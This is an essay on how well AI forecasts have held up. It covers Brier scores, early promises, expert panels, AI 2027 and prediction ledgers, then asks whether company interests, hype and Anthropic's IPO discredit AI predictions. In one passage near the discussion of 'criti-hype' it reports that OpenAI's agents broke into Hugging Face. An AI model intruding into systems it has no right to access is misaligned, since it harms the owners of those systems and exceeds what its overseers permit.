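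Brier score = average of (*p* − *o*)²

Here *p* is the stated probability, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25.

Suppose that two forecasters answer the same ten questions and that seven of the events happen. One forecaster gave every event 70%, and the other gave every event 95%:

Cautious forecaster: 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21

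Confident forecaster: 0.7 × 0.05² + 0.3 × 0.95² ≈ 0.27

The confident forecaster scored worse overall than someone who always said 50%, but better on each of the seven events that happened. Anyone who checked only one question would probably have trusted the wrong person. Even ten questions can be too few. If each event independently has a 70% chance of happening, the confident forecaster will still come out ahead in about 15% of sets of ten.

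A single miss can be just as misleading. Before the 2016 US election, the forecaster Nate Silver gave Hillary Clinton about a 71% chance, while some others gave her 99%. If she had won, the result would have favoured the others by a factor of only 1.4 (99/71). Her defeat favoured Silver by a factor of 29 (29/1). In *AI #194*, Mowshowitz uses this case to warn that if 2027 passes without an intelligence explosion, that won't discredit everyone who took the possibility seriously. He thinks they should lose some credibility, but only about as much as Silver would have lost if Clinton had won. Even well-calibrated forecasters will see half of all events happen later than the median dates they gave.

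Most people are too sure of their predictions, whatever they expect. In *Forecasting AI 2025 update*, Carlini (2025) describes asking his readers for ranges they were 90% sure would contain the answer. One question was what share of human contestants the best AI system would beat in a programming contest. The ranges were so narrow and scattered that no answer could fall inside more than half of them.

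### The first promises

In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, said that within ten years a computer would "be the world's chess champion". It took forty years, until IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. In 1960 Simon wrote that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Marvin Minsky, another founder, wrote in 1967 that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm". The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that an intelligence explosion would come in 1978. By 1970 he had moved his date for a machine far more intelligent than any human to about 1994, give or take ten years.

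All these dates were far too early. Muehlhauser (2016), in a review for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, checked the original texts to see whether people had always overhyped AI. He found that excitement about human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that later writers often exaggerate how extreme that excitement was. In the passage surrounding his 1960 prediction, for example, Simon expected people to keep their economic advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment and dealing with others face to face.

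The most extreme quotation may be invented. In 1970 Life magazine quoted Minsky as predicting "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it, and the same article got Alan Turing's first name wrong. The 67 British and American computer scientists surveyed in 1972 were much more cautious. About 27% expected human-level AI within twenty years, and 42% thought it would take more than fifty.

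Governments cut funding in several stages. In 1966 an advisory committee reported that no machine could translate general scientific text and that none would soon, and the US government stopped funding machine translation. In 1973 a report by James Lighthill led Britain to end its support for AI research at all but two universities, and the US defence research agency DARPA cut its AI funding at about the same time.

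Investment returned in the 1980s with expert systems, programs that applied specialists' rules to narrow problems. By 1986, one of them was saving the Digital Equipment Corporation an estimated $40 million a year. The industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988. In 1984, researchers who remembered the earlier disappointment warned of an "AI winter", which came at the end of the decade. Muehlhauser thinks most of the excitement of the 1980s was about useful narrow programs, so its collapse is weak evidence about forecasts of human-level AI. It is better evidence that a technology can work well in some firms and still disappoint investors.

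The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus criticised the field's methods in 1965, and Muehlhauser finds him largely right, for roughly the right reasons. But Dreyfus often wrote that a "digital computer" could not do something when he had argued only that the programs of the time could not. Neural networks, which run on digital computers, later did many of the things he had called impossible.

The early optimists had almost no measurements to extrapolate from. I. J. Good reasoned from the brain of a small lizard to a baby's and then to Newton's. His failed prediction is a good reason to distrust dates based on intuition, but it is weaker evidence against forecasts based on years of test results.

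### Ninety-five dates for human-level AI

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) examined 95 predictions, made since 1950, of when human-level AI would arrive. It reduced each one to a single year, using the midpoint if the predictor gave a range. Experts' dates were often fifty years apart. About a third of the experts (21 of 62) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years after the date of their prediction, and so did 13 of the 33 non-experts. The 15 predictions whose dates had already passed showed a similar pattern.

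They also tested the popular theory that people predict AI will arrive near the end of their lives, in time to save them from death. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's expected death, so the theory fit the predictions poorly.

Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts showed no special skill at predicting when advanced AI will arrive. They had expected this, because people develop good judgement when they get quick feedback, and nobody gets quick feedback on a prediction about a date decades away. They also argued that people can often predict when hard work will finish a project but not when someone will have a new idea. This is still a problem for forecasts that depend on someone inventing a new training method in time.

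The sample has weaknesses. Muehlhauser looked at 65 forecasts in a related collection and found that about 70% came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close circle of futurists, and people whom one blogger had interviewed. The 95 predictions also can't show that AI is always twenty years away. Someone who predicted in 2012 that AI was 15 to 25 years away named a year between 2027 and 2037, which many forecasters today would call reasonable.

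### Radiologists, code and agents

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said, "People should stop training radiologists now." He called it "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), AI Forecast Ledger's online record of prominent predictions, marks his as missed. The number of radiologists in the US rose from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023, and there is a shortage.

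The figures show that Hinton's advice was bad, but they don't test his forecast, which was about how well software would read scans. Even if software read scans better than doctors, hospitals might still need more radiologists, either to do the rest of a radiologist's work or because doctors ordered more scans once they were cheaper.

In March 2025, according to a paraphrase in the newsletter Think AI Prompt, Amodei predicted that AI would write 90% of code in three to six months. AI Forecast Ledger also marks this prediction as missed. Even if it had come true, the effect on productivity might have been modest. Redwood Research guessed that engineers would become less than twice as productive with AI writing 90% of their code. If writing code takes 40% of an engineer's time and AI does 90% of it without taking up any of that time, the same work takes 64% as long, which makes the engineer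 about 1.6 times as productive.

Altman wrote in January 2025 that "we may see the first AI agents join the workforce" that year and "materially change the output of companies". The word "may" makes this prediction almost impossible to refute, but AI Forecast Ledger marks it as missed. Intelligibberish's *AI Prediction Scorecard* (2026) gives it four points out of ten and calls it early rather than wrong. Companies did begin to use agents in 2025, but 74% still struggled to get AI beyond trial projects, according to Gartner figures cited by Intelligibberish. Altman's prediction about company output was therefore too optimistic for most firms.

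### Panels that expected too little

Forecasts of test results have mostly erred in the other direction. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 experts and superforecasters, and 38 of their 172 questions have since come due. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, these are the probabilities they gave to what actually happened in AI:

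| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a mathematics test | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The same people overestimated climate technology, so they weren't pessimistic about technology in general. Their median forecasts of how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air in 2024 were 32 and 60 times the actual amount. Individually, they also did no better than a formula that extended the current trend, partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen.

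Forecasters who were already expecting fast progress did better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports on 421 people, mostly junior AI professionals, half of whom expected machines to outdo human workers at every task by 2030:

| Question for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 is the human baseline) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
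| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

The FrontierMath forecast was almost perfect, but a result that came out during the survey helped. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* notes that OpenAI's o3 model scored 24% in late 2024. That was already above earlier respondents' median forecast for the end of 2025, and later respondents gave higher estimates. Overly optimistic forecasts were also wrong on some questions. For example, a Metaculus question on whether an AI would score above 85% on FrontierMath before 2026 resolved as "no".

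The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its official risk level in several areas. The median respondent gave a 60% chance for cybersecurity, 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and 65% for models acting on their own. All three happened, which gives this Brier score:

(0.4² + 0.7² + 0.35²) / 3 ≈ 0.26

That is slightly worse than always answering 50%, even though respondents favored the correct outcome on two of the three questions. Three questions are too few to judge anyone by, but the results fit the survey's general pattern of more accurate forecasts for benchmarks than for other things.

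Researchers' older forecasts did reasonably well on a broader set of questions. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared a survey of 352 AI scientists about 32 milestones with what had happened six years later, and concluded that the scientists had got the pace of progress "just right". The comparison dates from soon after ChatGPT appeared, so it doesn't cover the faster growth since 2024.

Earlier predictions also differed on when AI would match the best human forecasters. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, Silver expected this to take 10 to 15 years, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected one or two. On the institute's benchmark, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a Brier score of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for superforecasters (lower is better). Longterm Wiki (2026) cites an extrapolation of the trend in which AI would match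 superforecasters in November 2026, with a range from December 2025 to January 2028.

The institute announced in July 2026 that AI had probably reached parity on its benchmark. In September, an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting competition, for the first time, Hindustan Times reports in *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) withdrew his view from a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters, though he now works with a company that builds AI forecasters. Metaculus' *FutureEval spring results* describes a tournament in which professional forecasters still beat the bots, so parity may not hold everywhere. Cowen's estimate still looks much better than Silver's.

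### Todd's scorecard

*Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), published in October, makes the fullest case that people underestimated AI. Todd had argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, and many readers accused him of believing company hype. He now thinks he was too cautious. His 2025 article also described what would happen by the end of 2026 if the trend continued. He counts about three of those projections as on track and three or four as too slow.

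In August 2025 he joined the Forecasting Research Institute's panel and made formal forecasts, which he calls rushed:

| Question | Todd's forecast | Other forecasters | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | 32% | mostly lower | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (contest programming), end of 2026 | 23% | lower on average | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 6 hours | mostly about 3 hours | 3 hours passed in April 2026 |
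| Work tasks done with AI's help | 12% by 2027 | mostly 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% at the end of 2025 |
| Annualised revenue of frontier companies, end of 2026 | $225 billion | superforecasters: $90 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd counts the last three as within his range and the first two as misses, because both forecasts were far too low. Revenue is the only forecast he thinks may have been too optimistic. Like most forecasters, he also expected that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment, and so far it hasn't.

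He gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 he didn't know whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the fast and slow trends. He also misread small gains on hard tests. On an S-shaped curve, a rise from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%, because both roughly double the odds of a correct answer. A forecaster who treats the first rise as a gain of only two points will expect the same progress to lift a score of 10% to just 12%.

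Todd ranks superforecasters and the public as the most pessimistic groups and says AI experts did somewhat better. He finds that company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic, and that events they expected in six months tended to take six to eighteen months.

The timing of his scorecard favours his conclusion. Because a record score can only rise, an observer in October could already see that a forecast for December was too low, but not that one was too high. The survey of 421 forecasters avoids this problem because Epoch AI scored it after the year ended. Its forecasts were too high on some benchmarks, too low on others, and much too low on revenue. The scorecard and the survey suggest that most people expected too little, while those who already believed in fast progress were roughly right about benchmarks.

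### Mathematics, and walls that didn't appear

The largest apparent underestimate concerns mathematics. In December 2024, the research group AI Impacts asked over 1,000 published AI researchers when AI would solve an important open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, famous questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. Todd reports that their median answer was about 2054. In a later survey, reported in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040.

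In September 2026 OpenAI claimed a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which is about the equations of fluid flow. Mathematicians have not yet validated it, and Todd notes that doing so could take several years. In November Mowshowitz reported in *AI #196* that Anthropic's Claude and Levent Alpöge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, another of the prize problems. Anthropic had since shortened the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000 in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. This check makes an error in the reasoning unlikely, but mathematicians still have to confirm that the formal statement correctly expresses the hypothesis and that the proof contains no hidden assumption.

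If either proof stands, the median forecast of 2054 was 28 years too late. Todd had given only a 7% chance of this happening by December 2027, which would earn a Brier score of 0.86. He had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was one of the few who predicted such progress, and Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy". Nobody can give either man a final score on the prize problems until mathematicians have checked the proofs. But OpenAI has also claimed solutions to hundreds of less famous open problems, so Marcus's dismissal already looks much too confident.

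Marcus had made a similar argument about the whole field in a 2022 essay called *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*. GPT-4 came out a year later. The idea returned in late 2024, when reports spread that bigger training runs were bringing disappointing gains. OpenAI's perplexity data suggest that those reports were partly right, but people who concluded that AI as a whole would stall overlooked reasoning models. The sigmoid that Ge and colleagues fitted in February 2026 also failed within months.

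Narrower claims about what AI can't do have also quickly become outdated. One forecaster listed playing through a video game with little help among the tasks that AI would probably still fail at by the end of 2026. According to *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), that prediction was already wrong by June. Claude Opus 4.7 had finished Pokémon Red in May after about 112,000 steps, and a newer Claude model then finished Pokémon FireRed in about 50 hours.

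Such errors are easier to trace in forecasts built from separate parts, and a forecaster can then correct one part and keep the rest. In 2020 Cotra projected spending, chip prices and algorithmic efficiency to estimate when AI would transform the economy. A retrospective quoted in the discussion under Lifland and Kokotajlo's grading of AI 2027 finds that she was close on the first two. But algorithms improved by about 200% a year, far more than she had assumed.

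### How AI 2027 did

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, described month by month how AI might come to surpass people. When Lifland and Kokotajlo graded its predictions for 2025, they compared the speed of each change with the speed in the scenario. Their overall figure of about 65% conceals large differences:

- The scenario had SWE-bench Verified rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best score was 74.5%, less than a fifth of the expected gain.
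- OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.
- A company valuation of $500 billion came in October instead of June.
- The scenario gave the leading company an advantage of three to nine months over its rivals. The real lead was two months at most.

The grade for time horizons depends on which forecast one uses. Progress ran at 0.66 times the speed shown in the group's published graph, but that graph contained an error. Compared with a correct central run of the same model, progress ran at 1.04 times the expected speed. The total also depends on how one averages the predictions. Seven of the fifteen numerical predictions concerned compute, which grew mostly as expected, so counting every prediction equally gives 75%. Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred a lower total because they consider compute less informative about capability. They deserve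 credit for explaining both choices, but ideally someone with no stake in the scenario would do the grading.

The scenario looks better on some measures in 2026. Todd notes that it predicted the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. It also predicted that AI would speed up AI research 1.9-fold by the end of 2026, and METR's study of Anthropic implies a speedup of about 1.7-fold for October. But in a typical run of the original model, the 80% time horizon reached three working weeks by the end of the year. Claude Mythos Preview's was four hours in the spring. To reach three working weeks, the time horizon would have had to double almost five times in about eight months, but at METR's latest rate it would double about twice.

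Todd also points out that the scenario described the course of events its creators thought most likely, which was earlier than their median forecast. Some delay was to be expected.

### Why public ledgers look so much worse

On 4 September 2026, AI Forecast Ledger listed 11 predictions. Five had been settled, and only one of those had come true. That is far worse than the panels' record, but five cases are very few. If each prediction had an even chance of coming true, there would still be a 19% chance that at most one of the five did.

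The kind of question explains most of the difference. The one prediction that came true was that an AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a test with a fixed pass mark. Of the four that failed, Hinton's was about a profession, Amodei's was about most of the world's code, Altman's was about the output of companies, and Elon Musk's was that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The panels mainly asked about scores. The two records agree where they overlap, on the olympiad result, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance.

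The scorers' choices also affect the results. AI Forecast Ledger collects the "loudest" predictions, which are seldom forecasts of modest benchmark gains. Inhumain's *AI Prediction Scorecard* (2026), another ledger, doesn't usually penalise people for "cautious underestimates", so many of the panels' errors might not count under its rule. Turning a remark into a gradable claim can also change it. The ledger credits Eliezer Yudkowsky with predicting the olympiad success because he had bet on it against Paul Christiano. The bet shows only that Yudkowsky thought the event more likely than Christiano did, and his estimate could still have been well below 50%.

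Some predictions can't be settled even when they come due. *2025 in AI predictions* quotes a researcher known as Davidad, who guessed that by December 2026 "the RSI [recursive self-improvement] loop on algorithms will probably be closed". METR found that AI was already speeding up research at Anthropic but seldom contributed entirely by itself. To judge whether that counts as a closed loop, we would need a definition that he gave in advance.

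Deadlines also distort the count. A prediction that AI will do a job by 2030 can be proved right early, but it can't be proved wrong before 2030. The reverse is true of a prediction that AI won't do the job by 2040. Six of the ledger's eleven claims are still open. Most of the five settled claims had short deadlines, and bold claims with short deadlines are the most likely to fail.

### What each record supports

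| Record | What it mainly tests | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The 2022 tournament | Great improvement on testable tasks | Faster than forecast |
| The survey of 421 forecasters | The same, and revenue | Tests about as forecast, revenue much higher |
| Todd's scorecard | The same, and revenue | Faster than most people forecast |
| AI 2027, so far | The same, and revenue | Tests slower than forecast, revenue higher |
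| AI Forecast Ledger | Mostly work and surpassing people | One success out of five |
| Early promises and the 95 dates | Human-level AI by a given date | No success so far |

All the recent records support the basic claim that AI will improve, and the first four also support the claim that it will improve greatly within a few years on tasks that people can test. Even AI 2027, which predicted that test scores would rise faster than they did, was right that they would rise.

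The evidence on skilled work and the economy is mixed. AI revenue grew faster than almost every outsider expected, so customers are willing to pay. But AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) relays a report that OpenAI's revenue is running $20 billion below earlier projections. It also cites a study in which coding agents produced more code but no more finished software, because people couldn't review the code fast enough. Forecasters who expected little change in employment and GDP by now were right.

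Every forecast that AI would match or surpass people by a date that has now passed has failed. Such a record contains only failures until the first success, so it can't show that success will never come. A simple estimate of the chance of success after *n* failures in a row is 1/(*n* + 2). For the 15 failed predictions that Armstrong and Sotala counted, this gives the next one about a 6% chance. The rule treats the predictions as equally good and independent, which they weren't. It is a sensible starting point for a forecast that offers no evidence of its own, but forecasters with years of relevant measurements have reason to give a different estimate.

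## Whether the speakers' interests discredit the prediction

Three of the four predictions that AI Forecast Ledger marks as missed came from Amodei, Altman and Musk, who all run AI companies. People in that position benefit when others believe that AI will soon be much better. Investors pay more for shares in their companies, customers sign up early to avoid falling behind, and lawmakers ask them how to regulate what they are building.

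The speakers' interests could discredit the prediction even if no one is lying. Someone who expects slow progress will struggle to raise billions for computing power, so the people who run large AI companies are mostly those who expect fast progress or talk as if they did. According to an essay on hype in Tech Policy Press, many investors also urge founders to present the most ambitious vision they can, and people who hype a product often don't care whether what they say is true. Predictions made without caring about the truth would be no evidence of what will happen.

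### The money at stake

Anthropic's stock-market listing gives an idea of the sums involved. According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), the company sold about 980 million shares at $83 each and raised $81.3 billion, the most any company has raised in a base offering. Trading began on 19 November at $111.50 a share, which valued Anthropic at around $2 trillion. The shares closed that day at just over $97, 17% above the offer price, according to Stan's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (2026).

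Nearly all the money from Anthropic's IPO went to the company. Existing shareholders sold only about 24 million of the shares, worth about $2 billion, according to figures in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Staff other than the founders could also sell up to a tenth of their holdings on the first day. The founders may have to wait as long as a year, so they care what investors believe in late 2027, when it will be clear how the boldest forecasts for that year turned out. This gives them some reason not to promise too much too soon.

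Anthropic has also committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing. That is around 26 times its revenue in the year to September, and the company can hardly pay unless people use far more AI than they do now. It therefore has a strong reason to want others to expect rapid progress. The commitments also suggest that its leaders sincerely expect such progress, though they could be wrong, and much of the money they are risking belongs to investors.

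### Bender and Hanna's parallel with the Cold War

*On the Very Real Dangers of the Artificial Intelligence Hype Machine*, an extract from Bender and Hanna's 2025 book, argues that AI researchers have sold their field this way from the start. In the 1950s and 1960s Minsky, Simon and others wanted money from an American defence establishment that was trying to outdo the Soviet Union. Bender and Hanna accuse them of making huge claims with little or no evidence and of changing their criteria for success.

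Describing people as simple was one way to make human-level machines seem close. Minsky wrote in 1956 that human beings were "instances of certain kinds of very complicated machines". Joseph Weizenbaum, who built the early chatbot ELIZA, was alarmed at how readily people attributed agency to it and became a lifelong critic of AI. Minsky later founded a laboratory with plenty of Pentagon money. Bender and Hanna see the same practices in today's companies, but say the main reward is now a high market valuation. In the second quarter of 2024, venture capitalists put $27.1 billion into AI and machine learning, nearly half of all they invested.

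The history shows that bold claims about AI can attract money for years without coming true. It is weaker evidence about the present claims, because the early researchers' funders were paying for promised results, while Anthropic's customers are paying for something they can try. Those customers paid $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, up from $2.5 billion in the same months of 2025 (Moran, 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*). This revenue weakens the comparison with Minsky's grants, though it doesn't show that the next model will be much better.

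Most of Bender and Hanna's modern cases concern products that already existed. In 2022, for example, Meta promoted its Galactica model as able to summarise papers and write scientific code, then took the demonstration down after three days because the model invented citations. Such cases justify suspicion of a company's description of its own product, but whether models will improve by 2028 is a separate question.

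### Warnings as advertising

Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, extended the charge to people who warn about a technology when he coined the word "criti-hype" in 2021. *To Be, Or Not To Be?*, a 2024 paper on regulating AI that cannot work, explains the term as criticism that both needs and feeds the hype around its target. For instance, Senator Jeff Merkley worried that governments could use emotion-recognition software to pick out dissidents in a crowd with great accuracy. The software's makers claim that same accuracy, so his warning supported their claim.

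Vice introduced a podcast with Vinsel by saying that people tell you a technology could ruin us all when they are selling something. Critics of Anthropic call this "doom marketing", according to Bloomberg Government's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026). In *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (2026), the blogger Rod Trent writes that Anthropic already has a marketing department, called "existential risk".

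In *The AI Con*, Bender and Hanna describe a Senate forum in late 2023 at which Chuck Schumer asked everyone for their "p(doom)", the probability that AI kills us all. The answers ran from 0 to 90%. Bender and Hanna call such numbers fantasy and think they distract powerful people from harm that has already happened. In 2020, for example, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his young daughters because a face-recognition search had wrongly matched him to a thief. The wide range of answers does suggest that the guests shared little evidence. But years of data support the forecast that AI test scores will rise, and that forecast isn't fantasy just because people who make it also talk about doom.

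Whether a warning is criti-hype depends on whether the danger is real. Merkley's warning went wrong because it accepted the makers' claims without evidence. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so people could know the agents were capable of it without relying on a seller's claims.

Anthropic's prospectus is a partial test of the idea that talking about danger helps sell AI. If it does, the company should have stressed danger to the people about to buy its shares. At first sight, it did so. The prospectus warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, and devoted 93 of its 335 pages to risks. SpaceX devoted 38 pages to them, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*.

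However, companies commonly disclose a long list of risks, according to Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. John Coffee, a professor of securities law, explained in Hindustan Times' *Should Anthropic press pause on a potential $2trn IPO?* that disclosure limits a company's liability for fraud if disaster strikes. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* found that the filing mentioned existential risk only briefly and played down the danger "quite a lot". If he is right, Anthropic wanted investors to see a fairly normal company, which counts against the simplest version of the theory that its warnings of doom are marketing. The warnings could still be marketing aimed at customers, recruits or politicians.

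### What a motive does to a speaker's word

A car dealer who says that a car is reliable may well be right. The dealer's motive doesn't make the statement false, but it does make the statement nearly worthless as evidence, because the dealer would have said the same about a bad car. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, makes this precise:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the statement if the claim is true / chance of the statement if it is false)

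Take the claim that by the end of 2028 AI will be able to complete most month-long programming projects. All the numbers in this example are invented. A listener starts at 30%, which is odds of 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43, and then learns one of the following:

| What the listener learns | Chance of this if the claim is true | Chance of this if it is false | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI company's chief executive makes the claim | 95% | 85% | 32% |
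| A researcher with no stake makes the claim | 70% | 20% | 60% |
| Public test results, which outsiders can repeat, point to it | 80% | 10% | 77% |

The chief executive's claim changes the listener's probability estimate by two percentage points. A listener who concludes that the claim must be false because the executive profits from it would have to assume that executives make such claims more often when they are false than when they are true, which hardly any critic argues.

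When ten executives make the claim, the tenth adds almost nothing to the first, because they share the same motive and hear the same rumours. If they made it independently, the estimate would rise to 57%. A listener would learn more from the chief executive unexpectedly declining to make the claim than from another executive repeating it, because the estimate would fall from 30% to 12.5%.

The test results are equally good evidence whoever publishes them, as long as outsiders can check them. Naam, for example, used mostly OpenAI's figures to argue against the charts of AI progress, even though OpenAI would presumably have preferred a different conclusion.

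A company with a motive to promote a claim can still mislead people by choosing which results to publish. Suppose the company runs five independent tests, each with the chances in the last row of the table, and publishes only the best result. If the claim is false, the chance that at least one test looks good by luck is 1 − 0.9^5, or 41%. If the claim is true, a good result is almost certain. A listener who knows about all five tests should raise their estimate of the probability that the claim is true only to 51%, while one who doesn't know will wrongly raise it to 77%. Companies can prevent this by announcing their tests in advance or letting someone else choose them.

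### Calls for slower development

Defenders of the companies reply that a salesman doesn't ask the government to restrict his product. In June 2026, days after filing confidentially to go public, Anthropic suggested the world might benefit from slower AI development. Amodei went further in his September essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". Commentators thought he might have to postpone the listing or accept a lower price.

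Anthropic listed about ten weeks later at a price above its advertised range of $70 to $78. Its valuation of $1.5 trillion, counting shares promised to staff, was below the $2 trillion people had discussed in October, but nobody can tell whether the essay affected it. Altman also gave up less than it seemed. He said it would be "ill-advised" for OpenAI to go public in 2026 with so much happening in safety, but the company had already indicated that it probably wouldn't be ready.

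A call for slower development can also serve the company that makes it. David Karpf, a critic of technology executives' manifestos, points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Amodei's company, Anthropic, was winning the race he wanted to slow. Rules written for the largest companies could burden smaller rivals. In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist and formerly Donald Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026). Vice-President JD Vance said in September that the companies' pleas for regulation looked like "a bit of a Trojan horse". TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* noted that no company that backed Amodei had by then named a model it would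 delay as a result.

Anthropic offered to slow down only if its rivals did the same, so it would give up nothing if they refused. According to Mowshowitz, the company told investors that it would lose to its rivals unless it succeeded in using AI to help build better AI, the process that worries Amodei. But a company that was sincerely frightened could make the same conditional offer. A cynic and a sincere believer would have written much the same essay, so it should change a listener's mind only a little.

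Acts that involve a sacrifice are better evidence than statements. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, an essay on the conflict between the share sale and the call for a slowdown, rejects the charge of hypocrisy because Anthropic had paid "a real and continuing price" for one of its safety positions that spring. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* recounts that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that the leading companies were "gambling with our lives". A resignation is stronger evidence of sincerity than an essay, but it gives outsiders no new data on how fast the models are improving.

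On the day of the listing, Amodei promised that Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe. Public shareholders can't stop him, because the seven founders control 50.1% of the votes. If Anthropic held back a finished model for six months while OpenAI sold a similar one, it would be hard to call the delay marketing.

Some of a company's interests favour modest claims. Customers want a capable model, but regulators worry about one, so it isn't always obvious whether a company would rather overstate or understate what its model can do. In August, for instance, Anthropic said it was below its own warning threshold, which METR thought it might already have crossed.

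### Critics, forecasters and safety organisations

Critics of hype have something to sell too. Bender and Hanna have a book, *The AI Con*, and a podcast, *Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000*, that mock inflated claims. The book's jacket gives "definitely not" as the answer to whether computers are about to be better than people at everything. That is more certainty than anyone's evidence allows, though publishers usually write jackets. In the preface, dated late 2024, they wrote that they felt they were at the height of the bubble. Two years of rapid growth followed. The bubble may still burst, but announcing the peak too early is a timing error, like Altman's when he announced agents in the workforce.

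Marcus has built much of his public reputation on doubting the companies. He recently said there wasn't "a chance in hell" that Anthropic would meet its projections, and Mowshowitz replied that he would bet against anyone who offered odds matching that claim. If Marcus meant that the chance was below 1%, he should be willing to risk $50 to win $1. Someone who hesitates at such odds is less sure than they sounded. The same test applies to an optimist who claims to be certain of AGI by next year.

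Organisations that study AI risk have no shares to sell, but their donors will probably give more when the danger looks close. People at these organisations also talk to one another a lot. Mother Jones describes a small world in which Cotra, who works at METR, is married to Christiano, who sits on OpenAI's board. Both were among the people who raised the alarm in November. Their reasons may be excellent, but because they are married, their warnings aren't independent evidence. Mother Jones has an interest too, as it disclosed that its parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright.

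Forecasters mostly have their reputations at stake. The AI Futures Project became famous for predicting an early date and would look foolish if nothing happened, as would someone known for predicting a plateau if AI took off. In *Don't get distracted by the hype around generative AI*, Vinsel argues that businesses should ignore both kinds of forecaster and concentrate on the present, because futurists and analysts have forecast the effects of technology so badly. This is reasonable advice for a firm choosing software for next month, but it doesn't help anyone who has to decide now whether to build a power station or start a degree, since doing nothing also assumes something about the future.

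### Evaluators who need permission

Independent evaluators should be more credible because they don't depend on AI companies' profits, but they can still have ties to those companies. METR, one such evaluator, takes no money from AI companies, and none of its staff owned Anthropic shares when it studied Anthropic. But Anthropic offered one of the study's co-authors a job during the study. The co-author declined and disclosed the offer, and METR has since changed its policy to require anyone in that position to withdraw. METR has also acknowledged "strong social ties" between some of its staff and people at the companies.

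The larger difficulty is that METR needs Anthropic's permission. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an evaluator with a legal right of entry would report a large speed-up 90% of the time if there was one and 10% of the time if there wasn't. A listener who thought a speed-up 30% likely would raise that to 79% after reading such a report. If the evaluator feared losing access and wanted to please a company that liked the finding, it might report a speed-up 30% of the time when there was none. The listener should then go only to 56%, because the report would still be evidence of a speed-up, but much weaker evidence.

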